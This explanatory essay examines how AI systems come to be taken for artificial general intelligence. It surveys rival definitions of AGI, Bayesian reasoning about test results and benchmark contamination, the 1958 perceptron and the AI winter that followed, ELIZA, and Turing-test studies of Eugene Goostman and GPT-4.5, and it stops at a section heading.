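# Could an AI system convincingly appear to be artificial general intelligence, and how would the public and governments react?

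## What it means for a system to appear to be artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that humans can. The term distinguishes such a system from narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does one kind of task. Researchers agree on little beyond this outline, and no single definition or test of AGI is generally accepted. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article about military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. For years afterward, a small group who thought their field had settled for building game-playing programs used the term to describe their goal. Today AI companies name AGI as their goal, and the term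 appears in government strategies.

An apparent AGI is a system that a given audience takes to be AGI, whether or not it is. This has already happened for some audiences. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that large language models (the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) were already AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about then, and perhaps to the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Other specialists disagreed both times. The harder questions are which audiences a system will persuade, on what evidence, and what they will do about it.

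When a company announces AGI, or nearly does, people tend to argue about three questions at once: whether the system is AGI, whether the evidence supports the claim, and whether anyone believes it. These questions can have different answers. Someone who declares a program generally intelligent after chatting with it for ten minutes might turn out to be right, despite having poor evidence. A laboratory could also have an AGI that no outsider has tested, so its claim would be true but the public would have no good reason to accept it. Investors and ministers act on what they believe, whether or not the evidence supports it.

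### Four definitions

Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this into two conditions: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing each step. The definition judges a system by work that people would pay for, which is measurable, at least in principle. But *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, identifies two problems with it. Some abilities that most people would count as intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear market price. The wording also seems to require that the system be deployed in the economy, so a licensing law could keep a machine from being AGI. More recently,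 heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that give AGI less prominence than the charter did. A comparison of definitions by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes a cruder economic threshold of $100 billion in profits.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence by comparison with the human mind rather than by economic value. In Acumen's *Mind over matter*, he described a system that can perform "almost any cognitive task that humans can". In January 2026 he set a stricter standard. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him asking for "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the ability to produce a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity and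 a new genre of art. He also wanted physical skill. When Kantrowitz suggested that many would call such a machine superintelligent, Hassabis replied that it could not be, since individual humans have done each of these things. He has a point about each ability taken separately, but a machine that could match the greatest people in every field would exceed any one of them. People could argue for years about whether the same machine qualifies, depending on whether they require "almost any" human cognitive ability or "all" of them.

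ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems), starts from a different idea of intelligence. Its *ARC-AGI Series* describes AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The idea comes from the researcher François Chollet, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than the skills it already has. His measure takes into account how much the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new task lies from anything it had met. If two learners reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and played fewer rounds is more intelligent by this measure. ARC Prize (2025) also uses a working criterion that is easier to apply,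 under which AGI has arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

Morris and colleagues grade systems on two scales rather than setting a single threshold for AGI. The scales are performance (how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill) and generality (the range of non-physical tasks it can do). A pocket calculator, for example, rates high on performance but very low on generality. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. These levels can be used to compare rival definitions. Morris and colleagues think most of them correspond to "Competent AGI", while OpenAI's charter sets a bar nearer to "Exceptional". Scientific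 American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the paper doesn't specify which tasks should count or how many of them make a system general.

A hypothetical office agent shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose a developer trains an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps using software tools, on detailed records of nearly every desk job. It works unattended and does most of those jobs better than the professionals, but it needs thousands of attempts at an unfamiliar puzzle game where a child needs five. This agent meets OpenAI's definition, assuming that desk work makes up most of the work people pay for. It clearly fails ARC Prize's definition, and it fails the strict version of Hassabis's because it has produced no original ideas in physics. Assessors would probably disagree about where it belongs on DeepMind's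 levels, because it outperforms skilled adults at many tasks but Morris and colleagues regard the ability to learn new ones as a prerequisite for generality.

A system that could learn anything as quickly as a bright fifteen-year-old, but so far knew only about as much as one, would be AGI by ARC Prize's definition. It would not be AGI by the charter's, because no employer would replace an engineer with it yet.

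Whether real systems appear to be AGI also depends on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based purely on task performance. It did not hold under three others, including the psychometric approach of *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which requires both the versatility and the proficiency of a well-educated adult. It could not be judged under the economic family because there was too little evidence about jobs. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve limited trust and may be out of date. It is less surprising that the verdicts differ. Musser, reporting in *AI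 labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), similarly wrote that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while AI systems still lack essential faculties by others.

Aguilera Briones also concludes that better test results alone will not end the disagreement, because people with different definitions measure and care about different things. That seems right, and it lets interested parties push for definitions that suit them. Whoever sets the definition also determines when a company may announce success or when a law that mentions AGI starts to apply. Hassabis complained to Kantrowitz about AGI becoming "a marketing term for commercial gain". He also runs a laboratory that competes with OpenAI, and a demanding definition makes a rival's announcement look premature.

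### False alarm and missed arrival

An observer who has settled on a definition of AGI can still mistake a lesser system for AGI (a false alarm) or fail to recognise a system that is AGI (a missed arrival). A government that raises a false alarm may spend money and use emergency powers in response to a system that cannot do what people hope or fear. One that misses an arrival leaves a very capable system under rules that legislators wrote for a weaker one. Asking for more proof makes false alarms less likely but missed arrivals more likely, and no standard of proof removes both risks.

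The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words sound human. It is named after ELIZA, a simple conversational program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, and it can lead people to mistake a system for artificial general intelligence. The tendency is understandable, because until recently only people could sustain a conversation, so it was very safe to infer a mind from fluent talk. Morris and colleagues make a related criticism of the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and must say which is which. They write that in practice the test often shows "the ease of fooling people".

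The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. It leads people to overlook artificial general intelligence when it arrives. Musser describes this pattern without using the name. He writes that after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared, the field redrew the boundary between human and machine to keep the two apart. He adds that the leading AI companies now have the opposite interest and are trying to erase the distinction. The same announcement can therefore reach some people who are too easily impressed and others who have already decided to dismiss it.

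The uneven abilities of AI systems make it even easier to miss the arrival of AGI. Machines do not pick up skills in the order that children do. A system might surpass every specialist in programming and chemistry but still fail a household puzzle, and a sceptic could truthfully cite that failure for a long time. Whether the failure matters depends on the definition of AGI. Under ARC Prize's working criterion, it would rule the system out, while a "Competent AGI" needs only to do well at most tasks.

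### How much a passed test is worth

Most claims of AGI rest on tests. How strongly a passed test supports such a claim depends less on how hard the test looks than on how often a system that is not AGI would pass it.

Take an observer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is AGI. The system passes a test which an AGI would pass 95% of the time and a narrower system 50% of the time. Imagine a thousand systems about which the observer feels the same way. By the observer's own estimate, 100 of them are AGI and 900 are not. Of the 100, 95 pass. Of the 900, 450 pass. A system that has passed is therefore one of 545, of which 95 are AGI, and the observer's belief should rise to 95/545, or about 17%. In the usual notation of Bayes' rule:

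P(AGI given a pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.17

If narrower systems pass only 5% of the time, 45 of the 900 pass. AGIs then make up 95 of the 140 systems that pass, or about 68%. An AGI is as likely to pass as before, so this share is higher only because fewer narrower systems pass.

| How often narrower systems pass | Belief after a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
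| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 95% | 10% |

The table also shows why training towards a test weakens it as evidence. A developer who knows what the test contains can train a system on millions of similar problems. This raises the system's score, but it would also raise the score of any other narrow system trained the same way, which amounts to moving down the rows. In the last row, a narrower system passes as often as an AGI, so a pass provides no information. Chollet made the same argument in 2019 without the arithmetic. He argued that with unlimited training data, a developer can "buy" any level of skill at a given task, which hides how well the system would cope with anything else.

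Even without deliberate coaching, a model that learns from much of the internet may have been trained on the test questions or close variants of them, a problem researchers call contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's ARC competition, describes new forms of contamination, which arise because leading systems' reasoning remained tied to the knowledge covered in their training. Burnell and colleagues therefore want tests that are kept private until use, independently audited, and given in several formats, since a quirk of one format can inflate a score. Each of these measures makes it harder for a narrower system to pass. Live Science reports that critics have raised similar doubts about GPT-6 Astra's record scores, which they think owe much to heavy optimisation.

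Exams written for people rest on the unstated assumption that certain abilities tend to come together. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually also read a contract, follow an argument and notice when a client is lying, so the exam does not have to test for all of these. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine's score on such an exam does not support the same predictions as a human's score. In the example, an observer who sees a chatbot pass the bar exam may assume that the 5% row applies. That row is perhaps fair for human candidates, but the correct figure for machines is nearer the bottom of the table. People make the same mistake in the ELIZA effect, when they judge a machine by its conversation instead of an exam.

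This makes the AI effect seem a little more reasonable. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, people learned that a machine could win at chess without being able to do anything else, so they were right to treat chess as a weaker test afterward. But it is a mistake to dismiss a test merely because a machine has passed it, without independent evidence that a narrower system could pass it too. If an observer does this with every test, no result could ever count as evidence of general intelligence.

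Failing a test is often more informative than passing it. In the first example, a failure would lower the observer's estimate from 10% to about 1%, a far bigger change in the odds than a pass would produce. Morris and colleagues make the same point about five challenges from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which include understanding a film and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. They write that failing some of the challenges may show that a system is not AGI, but it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is.

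However, that inference from failure holds only if an AGI would pass 95% of the time, and testing conditions can lower that rate. The software around a model during a test, called its harness, controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. GPT-6 Astra's score on one ARC benchmark ranged from 62.7% to 99.9% depending on the harness. If an awkward harness lets an AGI pass the stricter test only 30% of the time, a failure should lower the observer's probability that the system is AGI from 10% to about 8%. An observer who does not know about the harness will lower it to below 1% and may fail to recognize an AGI. If fixing the harness raises the score, it is unclear whether the system has become more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including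 its built-in tools, because that is what people will use.

The percentages in the example are invented. Researchers can estimate how often narrower systems pass a test by building some and testing them, but they can't measure how often an AGI would pass, because there is no agreed AGI to test. An observer's initial probability that the system is AGI is also a matter of judgement, and it affects the result so much that two competent people can reason correctly from the same test and reach opposite conclusions. After a pass on the stricter test, an observer who started at 1% should move to 16%, while one who started at 50% should move to 95%.

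### How familiar the term is

Most people who form a view about an AI system do nothing of this kind, and some have never heard the term AGI. In 2024 an attendee at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked people there whether they knew what AGI stands for and, if they said yes, what it was. Of 38 respondents, 24 (63%) knew. Most of the others said no, a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one guessed "amazon general intelligence".

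The result surprised several AI researchers who heard about it. One suspected that some respondents knew the term and were showing their contempt for it, but the pollster thought they had seemed confused rather than dismissive. The sample is also very small. Even if the 38 respondents had been a random sample of everyone at the conference, the true share could plausibly be between about 47% and 77%, and the pollster simply asked whoever was walking past and willing to stop. Several people refused to answer. Two more said yes but left before giving an answer, and the pollster did not count them.

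The question was also about the term "AGI" rather than the concept. A respondent might have thought for years about machines with human-level intelligence under another name, or might have known what the letters stand for without being able to explain the concept. And people who attend a machine-learning conference don't represent a country's voters, many of whom will have seen the term, if at all, in a headline saying that AGI has arrived.

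## The perceptron of 1958 and the first collapse of funding

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research and Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, held a press event in Washington to announce a machine called the perceptron. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", which is close to what is now called artificial general intelligence. The usual history of the next fifteen years runs from hype to exposure to the first AI winter, a period when funding for and interest in AI fall sharply after researchers fail to deliver what they promised. Some parts of that history are better supported than others.

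### What the reporters saw

The perceptron did not yet exist as a machine. Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM 704, a $2 million general-purpose computer that belonged to the Weather Bureau. The sociologist Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes the Times's account of the test. The computer received 100 squares, each placed at random on the left or right of a field, and had to identify the side. It was right 97 times in 100 trials. Rosenblatt said that it had learned to tell left from right after thirty or forty squares, almost as a child would.

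Guessing would have given about 50 right answers, so the program had clearly learned something. But the result was almost no evidence of a general mind, because a very narrow program could have passed the same test. A programmer could have told the 704 to count the dark points in each half of the field and compare the totals. The novelty was that nobody had written such a rule. The program also had no concept of a square. Olazaran explains that it grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors. If Rosenblatt had scattered triangles and squares of similar size across both sides, the program could not have sorted them by shape.

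Rosenblatt told the Times that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant translation of speech was one more step away, though a difficult one. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he also claimed that it would be possible to build conscious brains that "could reproduce themselves on an assembly line". The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain, although it said in the same passage that nobody had built one.

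Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. His complaint about the headline was fair, but the reporters did not invent the large claims by themselves. Marshall Yovits, the Navy official who funded the project and appeared beside Rosenblatt in Washington, told Olazaran that a government body needs press releases to keep public support, and that Rosenblatt's laboratory had also welcomed the publicity. The reporters could see that the answers were right, but they could not judge whether a method that worked on squares would also work on faces or speech.

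### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt's team built the first physical version, the Mark I, in the late 1950s. It filled a room. Its 400 light sensors fed 512 "association units" through fixed, mostly random wiring, and these fed eight "response units", which gave the answer. Only the connections into the response units could change. Each connection had a weight, a number that set how strongly a signal counted for or against the response unit firing, and a small motor turned a dial to change the weight.

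A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. To train it, a person shows it a picture and compares its output with the right answer. If they match, nothing changes. If they differ, every weight changes by

change in weight = η × (t − o) × v

where t is the correct output (1 for firing, 0 for silence), o is the actual output, v is the signal on that connection (1 or 0), and η is a small fixed step.

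Suppose a unit has one input for "left" and one for "right", with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5. Each correction changes a weight by 0.4. The unit should fire only for "right". The trainer shows a square on the left. The total is 0.6, so the unit wrongly fires, and the left weight falls to 0.2. The trainer then shows a square on the right. The total is 0.2, so the unit wrongly fails to fire, and the right weight rises to 0.6. After these two corrections, the unit gets both cases right. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recalls a second Times headline, which claimed that an electronic brain "Teaches Itself". That was misleading, since a trainer had to supply the right answers.

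In 1960 Rosenblatt published a proof that this procedure always succeeds after a finite number of corrections, provided that some setting of the weights solves the task. For some very simple tasks no such setting exists. The standard example is "exclusive or", in which a unit must fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold θ:

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition on the weights |
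|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | a + b < θ |

The middle two rows require a + b to be at least 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, so the last row cannot also hold, however long the perceptron is trained.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, sending a strong negative signal that keeps the output off. Researchers knew this in the early 1960s, but they lacked a dependable way to train such a network. The learning rule needs the correct output for each unit it adjusts, and the trainer knows the correct output only for the whole network, not for a unit in the middle.

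### The rivals and their book

Specialists described these limits in print within about three years of the press event, but few newspaper readers are likely to have seen what they wrote. In a 1961 review of the field, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive or to illustrate the limits. In the same volume of the journal, Marvin Minsky, later of MIT's AI laboratory and already a critic of perceptrons, doubted that such networks could ever recognise "figures having two separated parts". Rosenblatt's own 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers.

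Minsky and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and their arguments at conferences drew spectators. Minsky favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules. One unnamed scientist later called Rosenblatt "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". Minsky told Olazaran that the perceptron groups "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and his collaborator Seymour Papert acknowledged that he and Minsky were partly motivated by wanting to stop funds going to misleading work. So the people best able to check Rosenblatt's claims were competing with him for grants. This does not invalidate their theorems, but their verdict went beyond what they had proved.

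In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied what happens to perceptrons as the picture grows. A real perceptron could compute exclusive or for two neighbouring points, because an association unit can take input from several sensors at once. But they proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of dark points is odd or even only if at least one association unit takes input from every point in the picture. In the Mark I, a unit could take input from at most 40 of the 400 points. They also studied whether a perceptron can determine if a figure is all in one piece. A figure can be too long for any one unit to take input from both ends, and drawn so that a change at either end joins it up but changes at both ends break it apart again. The response unit then has to compute another form of exclusive or, and it fails for the same reason.

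David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. That is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but a poor one of the machine the newspapers described, because a person can also count the dots.

On networks with more trainable layers, Minsky and Papert's book offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the evidence alone left room for other interpretations, and that this "official" reading won because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own funding and authority.

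He is convincing about the gap, but his own interviews suggest that technical failure mattered more than he allows. Bernard Widrow, who ran a rival neural-network project at Stanford, said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training networks with several layers. By about 1966, three years before the book appeared, he had moved to adaptive antennas, where the same mathematics worked well. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran short of money and ideas at about the same time and turned to symbolic AI and robots.

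The figures for Rosenblatt's funding are rough. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research remembered it having $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt never won ARPA's support, and Denicoff was certain that his attempts to raise more money had failed well before 1969. At a memorial in 1971, a Cornell colleague put Rosenblatt's earlier grants at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though his other projects, including experiments on memory in rats, may explain part of the difference. The colleague blamed the loss of funding on the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited it to research with direct military relevance. The amendment applied to every field, regardless of how well its research was going.

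Neural networks returned in the late 1980s with a method for training several layers, which generalised a rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published in 1960. Specialists took about three years to correct the exaggerations of 1958, but the opposite error, that neural networks had no future, lasted nearly twenty. Papert (1988), who was himself part of the standard story, remarked on its "fairytale resonances".

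### ALPAC and Lighthill

Rosenblatt's victorious rivals made promises as large as his. Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky denied having said it.

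Machine translation, one of the abilities Rosenblatt had thought within reach, was the first area to lose its American sponsors. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, which were paying for the work, set up a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to examine progress. US funding for the area dried up after the panel's damning 1966 report, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a 2023 column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM. The agencies had acted on a review they requested themselves. But ALPAC judged translation programs, and its findings had no bearing on perceptrons.

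In Britain the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1972) gave a lay person's view after two months of reading the literature. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he approved of factory automation and of computer models that helped psychologists and neurologists, but was dismissive of research into artificial intelligence for its own sake. By Haigh's account, he opposed the ambition to join the practical and biological work into a new science of machine intelligence, which was the part of the field aimed at general intelligence.

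The council published the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with replies to its criticism, including one from Donald Michie, whose laboratory at Edinburgh had the most to lose. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy, who was at Stanford, objected that Lighthill had no previous acquaintance with the field and named many authors but no specific papers. Lighthill was not competing for AI grants, as Minsky had been, but he was less independent than he looked. The Royal Society, drawing on research by the historian Jon Agar, says that the council gave him a strong steer about the findings it expected. Haigh goes further and says that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the report gave reasons for a cut that officials already wanted, and may have influenced them less than it seems.

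### How general the collapse was

*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) notes that people have considered Lighthill's criticisms a major cause of the slowdown in AI research. Haigh doubts that an attack on one British laboratory could have set off an international collapse. American funding changed in the same year for a separate reason. Congress, worried during the Vietnam era about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance. That hurt MIT, Stanford and a few other places that had received large contracts with little scrutiny. Their researchers also gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, so people may have mistaken the decline at these places for a decline across the whole field.

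Elsewhere the field was growing. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the 1970s.

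Joining a society is an easy way to show interest, so membership figures are poor evidence of whether laboratories had funding. Haigh's figures are therefore consistent with severe cuts at Edinburgh or MIT. But they are strong evidence against a general winter, which would require interest to fall as well as money. In Communications of the ACM, he dates the real AI winter to the end of the government-funded boom of the 1980s and describes it as a two-decade slump.

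## Judging a machine by its conversation, from ELIZA to GPT-4.5

In 1958, most people with an opinion about the perceptron got it from a newspaper. A few years later, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program people could judge for themselves by typing to it in English and reading its replies. Since then, conversation has been the easiest way for lay people to gather evidence about machine intelligence, and the Turing test turns it into an experiment.

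### How ELIZA kept people talking

ELIZA followed scripts that paired keywords with rules for replying. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly restates what patients say.

Suppose a student types, "I am worried about the exam." The program looks for keywords and finds "I am". It adds the rest of the sentence to a ready-made opening and prints, "How long have you been worried about the exam?" The student types, "My brother failed it last year." The script lists "brother" as a family word, so the program prints, "Tell me more about your family." It also changes "my" to "your" and stores the result for later. The student then types, "He cried for a week," which contains no keyword. The program can print a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or it can use the stored text to print, "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your brother failed it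 last year?"

The program had no information about who "he" was or what an exam is, even though its last question looks perceptive. If the student had typed "I am a teapot", it could have asked how long he had been a teapot. In a passage quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the computer scientist behind the world's first chatbot dedicated his life*, Weizenbaum noted that the "I am" rule works "independently of the meaning" of the words that follow.

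Casting ELIZA as a therapist also helped. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) repeats Weizenbaum's example of a psychiatrist who asks a patient about the fishing fleet in San Francisco. The patient does not conclude that the psychiatrist is ignorant about fishing, because psychiatrists ask questions to hear what patients will say. In most other roles, the program's lack of knowledge would soon have been obvious.

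### What Weizenbaum reported

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some people "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. His most famous story is about his secretary, who, in the version he published in 1967, had watched him work on the program for a long time before she asked to try it. She typed a few sentences and then said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He went much further in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, concluding that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

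The story of the secretary suggests that she found the exchange private, but it is poor evidence that she believed ELIZA understood her. By Weizenbaum's own account, she knew she was typing to a machine, and someone about to type something personal might want her employer out of the room whatever she thinks of the program.

Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, also question the details. Nobody has established that the secretary was the "young lady" whose conversation with ELIZA Weizenbaum published, though later writers often assume it. The MIT archives hold a March 1965 version of that conversation in which some of the woman's lines are different. When the program asks whether coming here will help, she replies that she might learn to get along with her father, whereas in the 1966 version she replies that she needs some help. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum tidied the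 text and probably drew on several conversations, and they speculate that the women were composites. In August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of the secretary's name.

This does not mean that he made up the program's abilities. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), researchers found the original code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again on an emulator. Shrager describes surviving transcripts from a Boston hospital where psychiatrists experimented with ELIZA in the 1960s. Researchers also found the hospital's script, which reproduced the conversations exactly.

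Weizenbaum's recollections of psychiatrists are perhaps more telling than the story about his secretary. He told the writer Pamela McCorduck that many psychiatrists around Cambridge were "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for treating patients. They were trained in the skill ELIZA imitated, so inexperience can't easily explain their enthusiasm.

Shrager argues that Weizenbaum wanted ELIZA to be a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine prints, and never meant to build a chatbot. The 1966 paper proposes making ELIZA's performance worse in controlled steps to find out when users stop believing in it. An unpublished outline signed by Weizenbaum describes further experiments on misunderstanding. In a 1962 article on how to make a computer appear intelligent, he had already joked that an AI programmer could measure success by the percentage of observers fooled,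 multiplied by how long they stayed fooled. This is convincing evidence that he was interested in how people interpret machines. It is less clear that this was his main reason for writing ELIZA, since he later told McCorduck more simply that he was playing with word patterns and needed a setting where ignorance would not show.

Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, so the ELIZA effect became famous through anecdotes. He had hoped that explaining the program would dispel its magic, but other people's copies of it spread much further than his explanation. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby company, wrote a version that travelled across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed another that was short enough for owners of the first home computers to type in.

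### Eugene Goostman

Weizenbaum noticed that his users' reactions amounted to a form of Turing's test. In 1950 Alan Turing had predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The organisers of a June 2014 contest at the Royal Society in London treated this prediction as a pass mark, so a program passed if at least 30% of judges took it for a human.

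Thirty judges each held five-minute typed conversations with a hidden person and a hidden program at the same time. Ten of the thirty, or 33%, mistook a program called Eugene Goostman for a human. The University of Reading, which ran the contest, announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program would have failed if two of those ten judges had decided otherwise.

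Eugene's programmers had it play a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, who spoke English as a second language. As with ELIZA's therapist, the character made almost any poor answer easy to excuse. Judges could attribute bad grammar to the boy's nationality, and ignorance or sudden changes of subject to his age. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it replied that the number was between two and four, perhaps three.

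Critics also objected to the 30% pass mark. Turing predicted that by the end of the century judges would identify the computer correctly no more than 70% of the time, but he did not say that a machine which reached this level would be intelligent. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) also attributes the threshold to later interpreters. A 30% standard is also strange when each judge is comparing a program with a person. A judge guessing at random would pick the program as the human half the time, so a program that fools 33% of judges is still noticeably less convincing than a human.

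### GPT-4.5 and the replications

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a stricter test in 2025. Their judges also talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, but then had to choose which one was human. A program passed if judges chose it about as often as the person, or more often. The 284 participants were undergraduates and people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

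| | Eugene Goostman, 2014 | GPT-4.5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 30 judges | 1,023 games, shared among several systems |
| Time for each conversation | Five minutes | Five minutes |
| Character | A boy of thirteen writing in a second language | A shy young adult who uses internet slang |
| How often judges took it for the human | 33% | 73% |
| Standard for a pass | 30% | About 50% |

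Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans in a classic Turing* reports 56% for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Both models had received a persona prompt, an instruction describing the character they should play. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. ELIZA, which the researchers included as a baseline, scored 23%, and GPT-4o scored 21%. Bergen said that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

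ELIZA's score is a useful check on the judges. They chose a program with no understanding over a real person nearly a quarter of the time, so some of them must have been guessing or drawing very little from what they saw. But if all of them had been careless, every score would have been close to 50%. The judges could tell the systems apart from people in some conditions, but not when GPT-4.5 used its persona.

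In an earlier experiment with an easier format, each participant talked to only one partner and decided whether it was human. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%. They judged real humans to be human more often than either program. A program can therefore pass as human at least half the time and still seem less human than people do, which makes the direct comparison in the later study more convincing.

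Jones and Bergen's paper appeared in PNAS in May 2026, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human in short text*. By then they had repeated the test with 205 new participants, fifteen-minute conversations and a newer model, GPT-5. Particle News reports that GPT-5 scored 59.3%, only slightly above chance and lower than GPT-4.5's 73%. The extra ten minutes may have helped the judges, or GPT-5 may have been worse at imitating a human. Because both the model and the time limit changed, comparing the two scores can't show which explanation is right.

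A Finnish team expected its judges to do better, since a model trained mostly on English might struggle with the Finnish language and Finnish habits. In the 36 games reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model passed under the rule the team had set in advance, which was that judges should not beat chance. But with only 33 definite verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 35% and 68%. A small experiment may fail to show that judges can beat chance even when they can, so under this rule a program is more likely to pass if the researchers run fewer games. The result does suggest that Finnish was less of an obstacle than the team had expected.

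### Why the result changed few minds about AGI

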